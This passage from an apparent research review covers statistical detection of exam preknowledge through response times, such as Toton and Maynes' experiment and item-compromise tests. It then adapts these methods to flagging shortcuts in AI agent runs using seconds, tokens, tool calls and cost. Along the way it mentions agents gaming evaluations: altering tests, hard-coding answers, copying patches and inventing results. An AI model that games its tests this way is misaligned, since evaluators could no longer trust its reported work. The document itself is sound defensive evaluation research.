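In simulations, researchers assume an effect of preknowledge and then measure how well a statistical test detects it. Finding the effect's actual size requires giving real people some of the questions in advance. Toton and Maynes did this with 93 psychology students at the University of Virginia, who took a retired 25-item GRE test of quantitative reasoning. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. One saw nothing in advance, another had 20 minutes to study 12 of the items, and the third studied the same 12 items with the correct answers marked.

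| | No preview | Items only | Items and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Average time per compromised item | 77 s | 33 s | 20 s |
| Average time per secure item | 98 s | 104 s | 124 s |
| Average score on the 12 compromised items | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Average score on the 13 secure items | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the secure items. On the compromised items, students who had seen only the questions took less than half as long as the control group but scored less than one point higher, so their scores alone would have given little evidence of preknowledge.

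The effect on speed was much larger than in the invented example. With the secure items as a baseline, the average log time on compromised items fell by 1.2 for students who had seen the questions and by 1.6 for those who also had the answers. The two groups took about 30% and 19% of the time they would otherwise have needed.

To detect individual students, Toton and Maynes calculated a z-value for each answer without fitting a full response-time model. They compared the log of the student's response time with the log times of control students who had the same result, right or wrong, on the same item. Control students who answered item 20 correctly typically took 32 seconds, and their log times had a standard deviation of 0.31, so a correct answer in 10 seconds would have a z-value of −3.7. On item 24, the typical time was 66 seconds but the standard deviation was 1.23, so a correct answer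 in 10 seconds would have a z-value of only −1.5.

They then used k-means clustering to sort 70 students into two groups, leaving out another 23 who had missing values. This procedure places two centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It uses no information about who had seen the items. One cluster contained 44 of the 46 students with preknowledge, and the other contained the remaining two and all 24 control students, so the TPR was 96% and there were no false positives. With only 24 control students, this is weak evidence of a low FPR, since a check with a true FPR of 10% would have an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

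The same method put 24 of the 25 items in the right group, misclassifying only item 24. Toton and Maynes suggest that students may have learned that item less well because it was second to last in the study packet, but its unusually variable response times would also have made preknowledge hard to detect.

The choice of comparison group affected the results far more than whether correctness was taken into account. The 60 students with preknowledge gave up to 720 answers to compromised items. When Toton and Maynes used the control students as the comparison, 521 answers in the data had z-values below −1.96. The number dropped to 57 when they used the whole sample, in which almost two thirds of the students had preknowledge. Ignoring correctness while keeping the control group lowered the count only from 521 to 504. A real exam has no control group, so they suggest using data from a pilot or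 from the first day of testing, before candidates have had time to pass questions on.

*The Effect of Item Preknowledge on Response Time* (Zopluoglu, Kasli and Toton, 2020) fitted a gated lognormal model to data from the same experiment, partly so that later simulations could use realistic changes in speed. The experiment probably overstates those changes, because the students had exact copies of the questions, studied them immediately before the test and had no reason to hide it. Leaked material is often worse than an exact copy. Toton and Maynes describe an earlier experiment by Tiemann and colleagues in which 20 people took a test and wrote down what they remembered. Students who studied cheat sheets made from these notes did not score significantly better than students without them.

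### A mock exam and real licensing exams

A field experiment at a German university produced a much lower detection rate. In *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020) gave a computer-based mock exam in an introductory psychology course and induced some students to cheat, either by showing them questions beforehand or by having them collude during the exam. Students could answer the questions in any order and change their answers later. The researchers wanted to know how to detect cheating in an ordinary course, which has too few students to fit a response-time model and uses questions that nobody has tested in advance.

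The researchers calculated 18 indicators for each student. Some used only the answers, such as the number of identical wrong answers two students gave. Others used the response times. One of these measured how much a student's division of total time among the questions differed from the average student's, and another was a version of the sum of squared residuals. Other indicators measured how often students changed their answers and how long the changes took.

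A classification tree that combined all the indicators, splitting students into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions, had a TPR of 42% and an FPR of 1%. Its overall accuracy was 0.95, but these three figures imply that roughly 7% of the students cheated, so a check that never flagged anyone would have had an accuracy of about 0.93.

Response times helped to separate cheats from honest students, but the best predictor was the number of revised answers. One likely reason is that colluding students go back and change an answer after hearing a different one from a neighbour. For some kinds of cheating, other data recorded by a computer-based exam are more informative than response times.

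In real exams, researchers usually don't know who cheated. Qian and colleagues found two suspicious candidates among 1,172 in one licensing exam. To keep the comparison group clean, they estimated the item parameters from an early sample of candidates and looked for preknowledge in a sample from late in the exam's use, when questions had had time to leak. Even if both flagged candidates were honest, the FPR was only about 0.2%. The TPR is unknown, so the result could mean that hardly anyone had preknowledge or that the method missed most of those who did.

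Xin and colleagues analysed data from a licensing exam that include a list of suspects. The exam had 170 items, 64 of them marked as leaked, and 1,624 candidates with complete data. After estimating the item parameters without the suspects, they applied their three tests. The Bayes factor identified 13 candidates, Sinharay's test 11 and the posterior probability 9, whereas the data set marks 41 as aberrant. The more lenient tests also flagged every candidate that a stricter test flagged, which suggests that the tests ranked the most suspicious candidates similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds.

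The figure of 11 out of 41 is not a true positive rate, because the marks are suspicions, not proof. Some of the 41 may not have had preknowledge, and others may have had it without becoming noticeably faster. The clearest cases usually involve evidence from outside the exam. Toton and Maynes mention one in which 139 physicians had their certifications suspended for soliciting or sharing questions through preparation courses.

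### Finding compromised items

Comparing compromised and secure items requires a list of leaked items, which exam boards often don't have. They can use the same kind of data to look for leaked items by checking each item across many candidates.

*A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* (van der Linden and Belov, 2023) counts how many of the candidates with suspicious response times on an item answered it correctly. If the item has not leaked, each candidate's chance of answering correctly should depend only on their ability and the item's difficulty. Suppose ten candidates have suspicious times, and each would have a 50% chance of answering correctly without a leak. The probability of nine or more correct answers would then be about 1%, so nine correct answers would be good evidence of a leak.

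In van der Linden and Belov's simulations, the test had nearly perfect power with no more than 10 candidates who had preknowledge, or about 20 when the items were easier and less discriminating. Easier items require more candidates because people often answer them correctly without a leak. If each candidate had an 80% chance of a correct answer, all ten would be correct 11% of the time without a leak, but all twenty would be correct only about 1% of the time.

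Another approach is to look for cheats and leaked items simultaneously. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, do this with a gated model in which both lists are unknown. In the notation of the lognormal model, their equation for response times is:

ln Tᵢⱼ = βⱼ − τᵢ − γξᵢηⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here ξ is 1 if the person has preknowledge and 0 otherwise, and η is 1 if the item has leaked and 0 otherwise. The reduction γ applies only when both are 1. A matching equation for the answers raises the chance of a correct answer in the same cases. The model therefore identifies preknowledge from a group of people who are all unusually fast and accurate on the same group of items. One person's fast answers could have many explanations, but fewer would account for thirty people being fast on the same twelve items.

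Chen, Lu and Moustaki tested the model in simulations and on a licensing exam, and found that response times improved detection in both. Their approach makes the demanding assumptions that everyone with preknowledge has seen all the leaked items and that any departure from the ordinary response model is due to preknowledge. Honest candidates with special training in one topic could also be fast and accurate on a shared group of items. The researchers suggest checking the ordinary model on data from before any leak. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) also relax the requirement for a known list, using a mixture model in which characteristics of both candidates and items can affect cheating.

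Many exams reuse their items for months or years, so the exam board also needs to know when an item leaks. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Liu, Han and Li, 2019) relies on the fact that adaptive tests choose items to suit each candidate's ability, so the share of correct answers to an item should stay roughly constant. That share is about 50% if guessing is impossible and 65% if a candidate with no knowledge has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. After a leak, it rises, either suddenly if someone posts the item on a popular website or slowly if the item spreads among friends.

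Liu and colleagues fit a curve to the daily share of wrong answers and test whether it is falling. They also use the curve to estimate when the leak began, which they define as the point when the share has dropped to 90% of its original level. An exam board can use this date to decide which candidates' results to review. Their method doesn't use response times, but these can speed up detection. *Detecting compromised items with response times* (2025) combines times and answers in a Bayesian method that looks for a change-point, the moment when an item's behaviour changes. In three simulations and an example from a real exam, adding response times made detection more accurate and more efficient.

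Checking hundreds of items after every exam also creates many chances for error. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, therefore control the quality of the whole pool. For each item, they calculate the probability that it has changed, given all the data so far. They flag as few items as possible while keeping the expected share of changed items among the unflagged ones below a chosen limit.

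For example, suppose five items have a 90%, 30%, 3%, 1% and 1% probability of having leaked, and the limit on the average for unflagged items is 2%. The average over all five is 25%. Flagging the first item lowers the average of the others to about 9%, and flagging the second lowers it to 1.7%, so the procedure stops. It has flagged the second item even though that item probably hasn't leaked.

The limit applies to leaked items that stay in the pool, not to sound items flagged by mistake. This makes sense for exam boards because test developers review flagged items before removing any, so a false flag means some extra work for them. Wrongly flagging a candidate for cheating can do more harm, so tests that flag candidates limit false positives instead.

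## What to measure in an agent run: seconds, tokens, tool calls or money

The exam tests based on speed all use only the time a candidate spends on a question. An agent's log contains several possible equivalents, which can rank models differently. *GateTruth* (2026) reports median resource use for seven models on eight chip-design tasks. Anthropic's Haiku used a third more tokens and slightly more tool calls than OpenAI's GPT-5, but finished in about a quarter of the time.

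### Wall-clock time and model time

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end. It is the closest match to response time in an exam, but evaluators start and stop the clock at different points. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) times agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The clock starts when the agent gets its instructions and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so the time excludes preparing the computer and grading the result. The times in *MobileCybench* (2026), a security benchmark, can include setting up and dismantling the sandbox. One recorded time is 134.6 minutes, although the agents have a two-hour limit.

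Part of a run's time is spent outside the model. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 89.5 seconds per desktop task. Carrying out actions and returning screenshots took 12.7 seconds, much of it a fixed pause after every action, and waits that the agent requested took another 1.1 seconds. Subtracting this environment time leaves 75.7 seconds of model time, which also includes the scaffold's own processing.

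The subtraction doesn't fully remove the environment's influence, though. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the 12.7 seconds to 0.3, the total task time increased to 99 seconds. Screenshots arrived before applications had finished updating, so the agent took extra steps.

Model time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can limit "working time", which AISI's *inspect ai.util* documentation defines as wall-clock time minus waiting time, such as delays before retrying a refused request. Working time can be too low if another tool call or sub-agent keeps running during the wait, and it still includes slow text generation on a busy server.

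Faster serving modes shorten a run even though the agent does the same work. If a provider doubles a model's speed and nearly all of a run is model time, the log time falls by about ln 2, or 0.69. With a discrimination of 2, that lowers the standardized residual by about 1.4. Parallel tool calls also shorten wall-clock time, because five tests that run simultaneously take only as long as the slowest.

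Despite these problems, seconds are the best measure for detecting some shortcuts. Training a machine-learning model can take hours of computation but require only one short command. An agent that invents its results, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, might save few tokens but skip all of that computation. For such tasks, an evaluator should record the time spent running tools separately.

### Output tokens

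Output tokens are everything the model writes, including its reasoning, code and commands. Server load and serving speed don't affect the count, so Aggarwal and colleagues use it to compare agents on equal terms. They add the recorded environment time to the time the output would take at 100 tokens per second.

A run that uses fewer output tokens can take longer. On the desktop tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task at low reasoning effort and 4,125 at medium effort, but it took 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium. It was slower at low effort because it made more mistakes with less reasoning and needed 56 model calls instead of about 33.

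Hidden reasoning makes the token count harder to verify. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens without showing the text. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used a connection to GPT-5.4 that gave no separate count for reasoning, so its effect was visible only indirectly, in the ratio of output tokens to visible text. The median request used 0.46 output tokens per byte of visible text with low reasoning effort and 0.34 with reasoning off.

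*NatureBench* (2026) had incomplete output token counts for some models, so it estimated them from the visible text at four characters per token. This estimate leaves out hidden reasoning, so an agent that reasoned at length could appear to have done little work. The provider's billing record is a better source. *SentinelBench* (2026) lets agents report their own token use in a file, which is reasonable for comparing efficiency but unsuitable for catching an agent that cheats.

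Output tokens should fall when a shortcut replaces a lot of reasoning or writing. The nine-line file that makes every SWE-bench test pass is much shorter than a large bug fix but longer than a one-line fix.

### Total tokens

Total tokens also include everything the model reads. *FlowPlan* (2026) adds up four counts that providers report: new input, input stored in a cache, input retrieved from the cache, and output. A cache lets the provider reuse its processing of text it has already seen.

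Input accounts for nearly all the tokens in an agent run, as Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 long software tasks such as building a C compiler or a clone of Slack. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. All the runs together used 36.3 billion input tokens and 193 million output tokens, so output was about 0.5% of the total. Most of the input was repeated context, because the scaffold resends the instructions, tool definitions and earlier tool output with every call.

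As a result, total tokens grow faster than the number of calls. If the first call has L input tokens and each call adds g tokens to the context, then n calls read this many tokens:

nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

If the context starts at L = 10,000 tokens and grows by g = 2,000 with each call, the model reads 22,000 tokens over two calls and 136,000 over eight, which is about six times as many tokens for four times as many calls.

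The token total also depends on the order of the steps. Ouyang and colleagues derive a formula in which each token that enters the context adds one token to every later call. If an agent makes 30 calls and opens a 20,000-token file in call 2, the file adds 560,000 tokens to the total. If it opens the file in call 29, the file adds only 20,000. Scaffolds that delete old material from the context also change the total. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a method that cut input tokens by up to 59.7% without reducing success.

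A low token total should reveal an agent that copies a patch from the version history before reading much source code, but an agent that skips testing would also have a low total. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 122 "lucky passes", in which an agent got a correct patch through a poor process. Passes in which the agent made a minimal fix and never verified it used 34,000 tokens on average, while those with excessive exploration used 40 times as many.

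### Tool calls

The number of tool calls doesn't depend on server speed, prices or hidden reasoning, but it does depend on how much the agent packs into each call. On a desktop, an agent can click a field, type some text and press Enter in one call or three. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

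Agents also repeat tool calls. In SWE-Marathon, 32% of the tool calls in the open-source scaffold Terminus 2 duplicated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Counting only distinct calls would remove some of this noise, but it would also exclude legitimate work, such as rerunning a test after changing the code.

A low tool-call count is most informative when doing the task honestly requires several separate calls, as in the log search that o3 finished in two calls instead of about eight. It is less informative when an agent can write one script for the whole job, because a script with hard-coded answers takes as many calls as one that computes them.

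### Cost

Cost weights each kind of token by its price. *SentinelBench* favours cost because it combines input and output tokens in a single figure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that token counts can't be compared across models or providers, and recommends reporting the cost in dollars along with the price list.

The cost of a run may depend more on what the model reads than on what it writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. An output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a token read from the cache, but the agent read so much cached context that cache reads were still the largest expense.

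Prices vary between models and over time. In *ReproBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most expensive model at $1.92 per run, although GLM-5.2 processed more tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price within two quarters. Any run after such a drop would look suspiciously cheap against an older baseline in dollars.

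Evaluators can avoid this by storing token counts and applying one dated price list to all of them. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) does this and charges the prompt that all runs share at the cached rate. Otherwise, a run could look more expensive just because it was the first to put that prompt in the cache. Desai and colleagues leave cached prices out of their price list because these differ too much between providers.

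Dollars are a sensible measure for deciding which agent to buy. A check for shortcuts mostly compares runs by the same agent, so it doesn't need a unit for comparing different agents, and converting to dollars would add another source of error.

The table shows which shortcuts each measure should catch or miss, judging by how the shortcuts work:

| Measure | Should catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
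| Tool time | Inventing results instead of training a model | Copying an answer that takes seconds to compute |
| Model time or output tokens | Altering the tests instead of writing a long fix | Altering the tests when the fix is one line |
| Total tokens or cost | Copying a patch before reading the code | Copying a patch after a long search |
| Tool calls | Copying a finished answer instead of working through several steps | Hard-coding answers in a single script |

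No single measure detects every shortcut, but using several produces more false alarms. Three independent checks with a false positive rate of 5% each would together flag about 14% of honest runs. Real measures are correlated, so the actual figure would be between 5% and 14%.

### The respondent is the model, scaffold and settings

The scaffold affects resource use too much to treat the model alone as the equivalent of a person taking an exam. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex, a twelvefold difference. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Most of these runs failed, so part of the gap could come from agents giving up earlier in one scaffold than in the other.

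An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment for each scaffold, because the direction of the difference varies. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same SWE-bench Verified tasks in two scaffolds, with these median token counts:

| Model | DeepSeek Harness | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 245,000 | 315,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 471,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 334,000 | 254,000 |
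| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 281,000 | 337,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 526,000 | 212,000 |

OpenHands used 82% more tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 but 60% fewer with Qwen3.8-27B.

Settings also affect speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the desktop tasks at both low and medium reasoning effort, but took 127 seconds per task at low effort and 250 at medium. Each combination of model, scaffold and settings is therefore a separate respondent and needs its own speed parameter. Times in seconds can also depend on the date of the run, because providers can change how fast they serve a model.

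### Time limits and crashes

Many runs end because they reach a limit. Desai and colleagues set time limits of 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and didn't tell the agents what they were. Of 526 failures they attributed to the agents, 165 were timeouts. Statisticians call such run times censored. If a two-hour limit stops an agent, the evaluator knows only that it needed more than two hours.

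Leaving out runs that hit the time limit distorts the baseline. Suppose honest runs of a task have a median of 100 minutes, the standard deviation of their log times is 0.5 (α = 2), and the limit is 120 minutes. About 36% of runs would hit the limit. If the evaluator fits the lognormal model only to the others, the fitted median drops to 75 minutes and the standard deviation to 0.34. An honest 30-minute run then has a residual of −2.7 instead of −2.4, so it is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

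Treating the time as 120 minutes would also be wrong. The usual solution is to fit the model using the probability that each censored run would take more than 120 minutes, instead of the probability of an exact time. This assumes that the agent would have succeeded eventually. According to AISI's *setting limits* guide, evaluators nearly always score runs that hit a limit as incorrect. AISI has found that fixed compute budgets can underestimate what agents can do, so some of these runs probably would have passed with more time, but others might never have finished.

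Limits on tokens or money censor runs in the same way, but the recorded cut-off is not always exact. *GateTruth*, for example, checks its budgets only between steps, so a long tool call can overshoot them.

Crashes create the opposite error, since a run that crashes immediately looks extremely fast. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs and found that 141 had crashed before the agent took a single step. A check limited to passing runs would never flag these crashes, but they can distort a baseline. For four runs of 600 seconds and one crash after 5 seconds, the mean log time corresponds to 230 seconds, and the standard deviation is 2.1 log units. A shortcut that takes 120 seconds would then have a residual of only −0.3 standard deviations.

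### Repeated runs of the same task

Exam researchers can't learn how much a candidate's time on a question varies by asking the question ten times, because the candidate would remember it. An agent can start each run in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier attempts. The evaluator can therefore measure the honest spread directly, without first separating the task's time intensity from the agent's speed:

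1. Collect several honest passes by the same respondent on the same task.
2. Take the log of each run's resource use and calculate the mean and standard deviation, s.
3. For a new run, subtract the mean from its log and divide by s√(1 + 1/m), where m is the number of earlier runs.
4. Compare the result with a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s.

The cut-off for a 1% false positive rate is −3.7 with five earlier runs and −2.5 with 20. It would be −2.3 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

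Runs vary partly because every tool result becomes part of the context. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that this text influences what the model does next, just as the model's own writing does, so a small early difference can lead to a different sequence of actions. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest by the same model on the same task. If log costs are normally distributed, a twofold range over four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.34, or a discrimination of about 3.

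Repeated runs vary more on some tasks than on others. Bai and colleagues found more variation on expensive tasks, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore produce too many false alarms on some and miss too much reward hacking on others. Small differences are also hard to interpret. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which ran each task ten times on clean code and ten times on messy code, warns that a 10% difference on one task may be noise.

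Repeated runs can also mislead when a task has more than one honest solution. On one of Aggarwal's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs passed, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. The two-batch run filled the whole column with one formula and took 40 seconds, while the seven-batch run entered separate formulas and took 97 seconds. Against a baseline of the other four runs, the two-batch run scores −7.1, far below the 1% cut-off of −4.5, although it was honest. Most tasks varied less, and the median difference between the longest and shortest of the five runs was one batch.

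The baseline should contain only passing runs. On a SWE-Marathon task to translate a robotics program from one machine-learning library to another, passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing runs 9.0 million. Desai and colleagues found no successful hacks in the benchmark, so a baseline that included failures would have made honest passes look suspicious. On a task about aligning protein networks, the medians were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million. These figures combine different models and scaffolds, so some of the fourfold gap on the robotics task may reflect which agents could pass.

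The main weakness of using repeated runs as a baseline is that an agent may take the same shortcut every time. The baseline then consists of hacked runs, and a rare honest run looks unusually slow. The evaluator needs another baseline, but human estimates of difficulty are a poor one. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

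Runs by other agents are a better source, and some benchmarks publish them. *SkillsBench* (2026) records tokens and time for every run by 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and costs for 10 of them. To use such data, evaluators must separate the demands of each task from the speed of each agent, as the lognormal model does for exams.

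## Fitting response-time models to language models and agents

A benchmark that records the time and resources each run uses produces data much like an exam's, with agents as candidates and tasks as items. Xu and colleagues have come closest to fitting an exam response-time model to such data with their *Latency-Response Theory Model* (LaRT), published in December 2025. They applied van der Linden's hierarchical model to language models answering mathematics questions, using chain-of-thought length in place of response time.

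### The Latency-Response Theory model

For language model i and question j, LaRT has one equation for accuracy and one for length:

P(correct) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

ln Tᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + εᵢⱼ

T is the number of tokens the model writes before its final answer. The time intensity ω measures how much reasoning a question typically takes, and τ is the model's speed. A discrimination parameter φ multiplies speed, as in the LNIRT program. The error ε is normally distributed, with a separate variance λ for each question. In the accuracy equation, θ is ability, and a lower b means a harder question.

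Ability and speed each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, and their correlation ρ is estimated from the data. This correlation lets length improve the estimate of ability. If ρ is −0.8, the value in the paper's simulations, knowing a model's speed exactly reduces the standard deviation of its ability from 1 to 0.6, even before any answers are scored.

The fitting procedure repeatedly draws a plausible ability and speed for each model, then adjusts the question parameters to fit the draws so far. After these rounds, it holds the question parameters fixed and finds each model's most probable ability and speed.

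Xu and colleagues collected answers from over 80 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets of competition mathematics: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). Models answered with and without a worked example in the prompt, and each combination of model and prompt counted as a respondent. The researchers removed respondents that got nothing right, which left 138.

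They capped the chain of thought at 10,240 tokens, and the length equation has no term for chains that hit the cap. They counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer. A tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens from the same text makes a model look slower by about 0.18 on the log scale. This shift has little effect on the residuals because the model's speed parameter absorbs it.

On all four benchmarks, more capable models reasoned longer, and the correlation was stronger on the harder benchmarks. Xu and colleagues then tested how well LaRT predicts whether answers are correct. They combined the three smaller benchmarks and estimated the question parameters from 100 of the respondents. For the other 28, they estimated ability from four fifths of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest. The mean absolute error was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for a standard item response model that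 ignores length. (A prediction of a 70% chance of a correct answer has an error of 0.3 if the answer is correct.) The gain depended on which fifth of the questions they held out. For one fifth, the error fell from 0.391 to 0.235, but for another it fell only from 0.190 to 0.177.

LaRT ranks models but does not detect cheating. It treats long reasoning as evidence of ability, so on AIME25 it ranked a Qwen model with 14 correct answers and an average of 5,922 tokens above another Qwen model with 15 correct answers and an average of 5,168 tokens. A model that had memorised the answers and wrote them down after a few lines would probably get a somewhat lower ability estimate, but LaRT would not flag it.

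The correlation is also across models and may not hold within a single model. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same agent on the same task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off.

An evaluator could easily extend LaRT to check for shortcuts by computing the standardized residual of each answer, (ln T − ω + φτ)/√λ, and flagging correct answers for which it is very low. It is much less certain that this would work for agents. A chain of thought on a mathematics question involves no tools or files, and Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task.

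Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose a lognormal model meant for agents as well. They argue that response times from AI systems mostly reflect hardware, batching and network delays, so their equation has an extra term for such influences:

ln Tᵢⱼ = (time intensity) + (sensitivity × deliberation) + β′Zᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Deliberation, the reverse of speed, is a model's tendency to spend computation. Z contains measured conditions such as server load, batch size and decoding settings, and the coefficients β give the effect of each. Jo and Wilson do not fit this equation to data. The equation's usefulness depends on whether agents meet the assumptions that exam researchers make about people.

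### A large population of independent respondents

Van der Linden had 2,000 test takers for 48 items, whereas an evaluator may have results from only ten agents. Estimates of item parameters can be unreliable with so few. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran into this problem even with 192 language models. They fitted a model of right and wrong answers to eight safety benchmarks and checked it by splitting the language models into two halves. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. An item's estimated discrimination goes to infinity if the item happens to separate high scorers from low scorers perfectly. Priors that pulled extreme estimates back raised the share kept from 28% to 68%.

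Costs are more informative than right-or-wrong marks, so a lognormal model can work with fewer respondents. With only 50 respondents, LaRT estimated question parameters much better when it included response lengths, but with 75 or more the two methods did about equally well. With ten agents and one run each, the estimated spread of log costs on a task is still uncertain by about 24%, so a residual calculated as −2.6 could easily be −2.1 or −3.4.

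Agents are also related in ways that exam candidates usually are not. LaRT assumes that abilities and speeds are independent across respondents, but its data contain the same model under two prompts and many models from the same family. Xu and colleagues suggest giving each family its own distribution of ability and speed. This would help with general similarities, but related models may also share habits on particular tasks. If the residuals of models from one family have a correlation of 0.5 on a task, twenty of those models provide about as much information on the task's time intensity as two unrelated models.

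Shared habits matter even more for methods that look for a group of respondents who are fast on the same items, such as the model by Chen, Lu and Moustaki. Five models with overlapping training data might all be fast on the same twelve tasks because they memorised the answers or because they learned the same efficient method.

A correlation between agents' results is not enough to show dependence, though. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared which tasks different models could complete and reported an average correlation of about 0.73 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Much of this could reflect that some tasks are harder than others, which an item parameter already covers.

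### Constant speed across tasks

Agents fit this assumption better than people do in one respect. An agent that starts each task in a fresh environment cannot get tired, run short of time for later tasks or warm up over the first few.

There is also evidence that agents have something like a stable speed. Bai and colleagues compared eight models on 230 tasks that all of them solved and 100 that none of them solved, and the models ranked in much the same order by token use on both sets. But the increase in token use on failed tasks differed by model. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million extra tokens, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million. A speed estimated partly from failures would therefore be wrong for passes, more so for some models than others.

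Time intensity also applies well to language models. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models on 100 programming-contest problems in four languages. For each model, they fitted a regression with a separate baseline for every problem. Differences between problems explained 73% to 97% of the variance in output tokens.

But the cost of switching language depended on the model. For three of the models, the ratios to the cost of the same problem in Python were:

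| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Gemma's ratios for Java and Rust could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 needed 57% more tokens in Rust, a difference of 0.45 on the log scale. If an evaluator estimated GLM-5.2's speed from Rust tasks and then gave it Python tasks, it would look suspiciously fast on all of them. Secure and compromised tasks should therefore involve similar work, or the evaluator should estimate a separate speed for each kind of work.

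Reasoning effort doesn't shift costs by a constant amount either. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks at three effort settings. The highest setting cost between 3.6 and 6.5 times as much as the lowest, depending on the task. A discrimination parameter like LaRT's φ could represent this variation, but estimating it requires data from several settings or agents on every task.

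Models write more slowly as their context fills up, which complicates measuring in seconds. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that the median speed in OpenAI's Codex fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to 55 with 185,000. A shortcut that ends a run early therefore saves tokens and also avoids the slowest part of the run.

### Log costs with a single peak

The lognormal model assumes that an agent's log costs on one task form a single bell curve, with about the same spread for cheap and expensive tasks. Smékal's data are a good test because they contain 15 repeats of each combination of task, prompt and effort. The typical standard deviation of log cost was 0.29, equivalent to a discrimination of about 3.4. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, as the model implies. The spread of log cost did not differ noticeably between prompts, which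 ranged from a full specification to a bare user story.

Pooled response times can have two peaks without violating the assumption. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), Grok 4's median response time was 17 seconds on text questions and 134 seconds on questions with figures. Giving each question its own time intensity accounts for this difference.

A more serious problem is that a task can have several honest strategies. Wu and colleagues observed that agents sometimes avoid an unfamiliar programming language by writing and debugging a Python version, then translating it. An agent that does this on only some runs has two typical levels of time and resource use for the same task.

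Suppose an agent uses a slow honest strategy on 95% of runs and a fast honest one on the other 5%. The fast strategy's mean log cost is lower by 1, and log cost has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each strategy. A single normal curve fitted to all the runs has a 1% cut-off about 0.91 below the slow strategy's mean. This cut-off flags 61% of the honest fast runs, which raises the overall false positive rate to 3.2%. If the baseline has only 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that none of them used the fast strategy. The cut-off would then be stricter and flag even more of the fast runs.

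A mixture model, such as Huang's model with a faster and a slower mode, would fit these costs better. Someone would still have to read a run from each mode to find out whether the agent was honest in the fast one.

### Independence between runs and tasks

In the exam model, response times on different tasks are independent once speed and time intensity are known. Results from repeated runs cast doubt on this assumption for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If repeated runs were independent given a task's length and a model's general ability, about 60% of the sets of repeats would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. An AI model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for a reason specific to that model and task.

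The same is probably true of costs, since an agent may know one software library unusually well. An evaluator can allow for this with another term in the lognormal model, for run r of agent i on task j:

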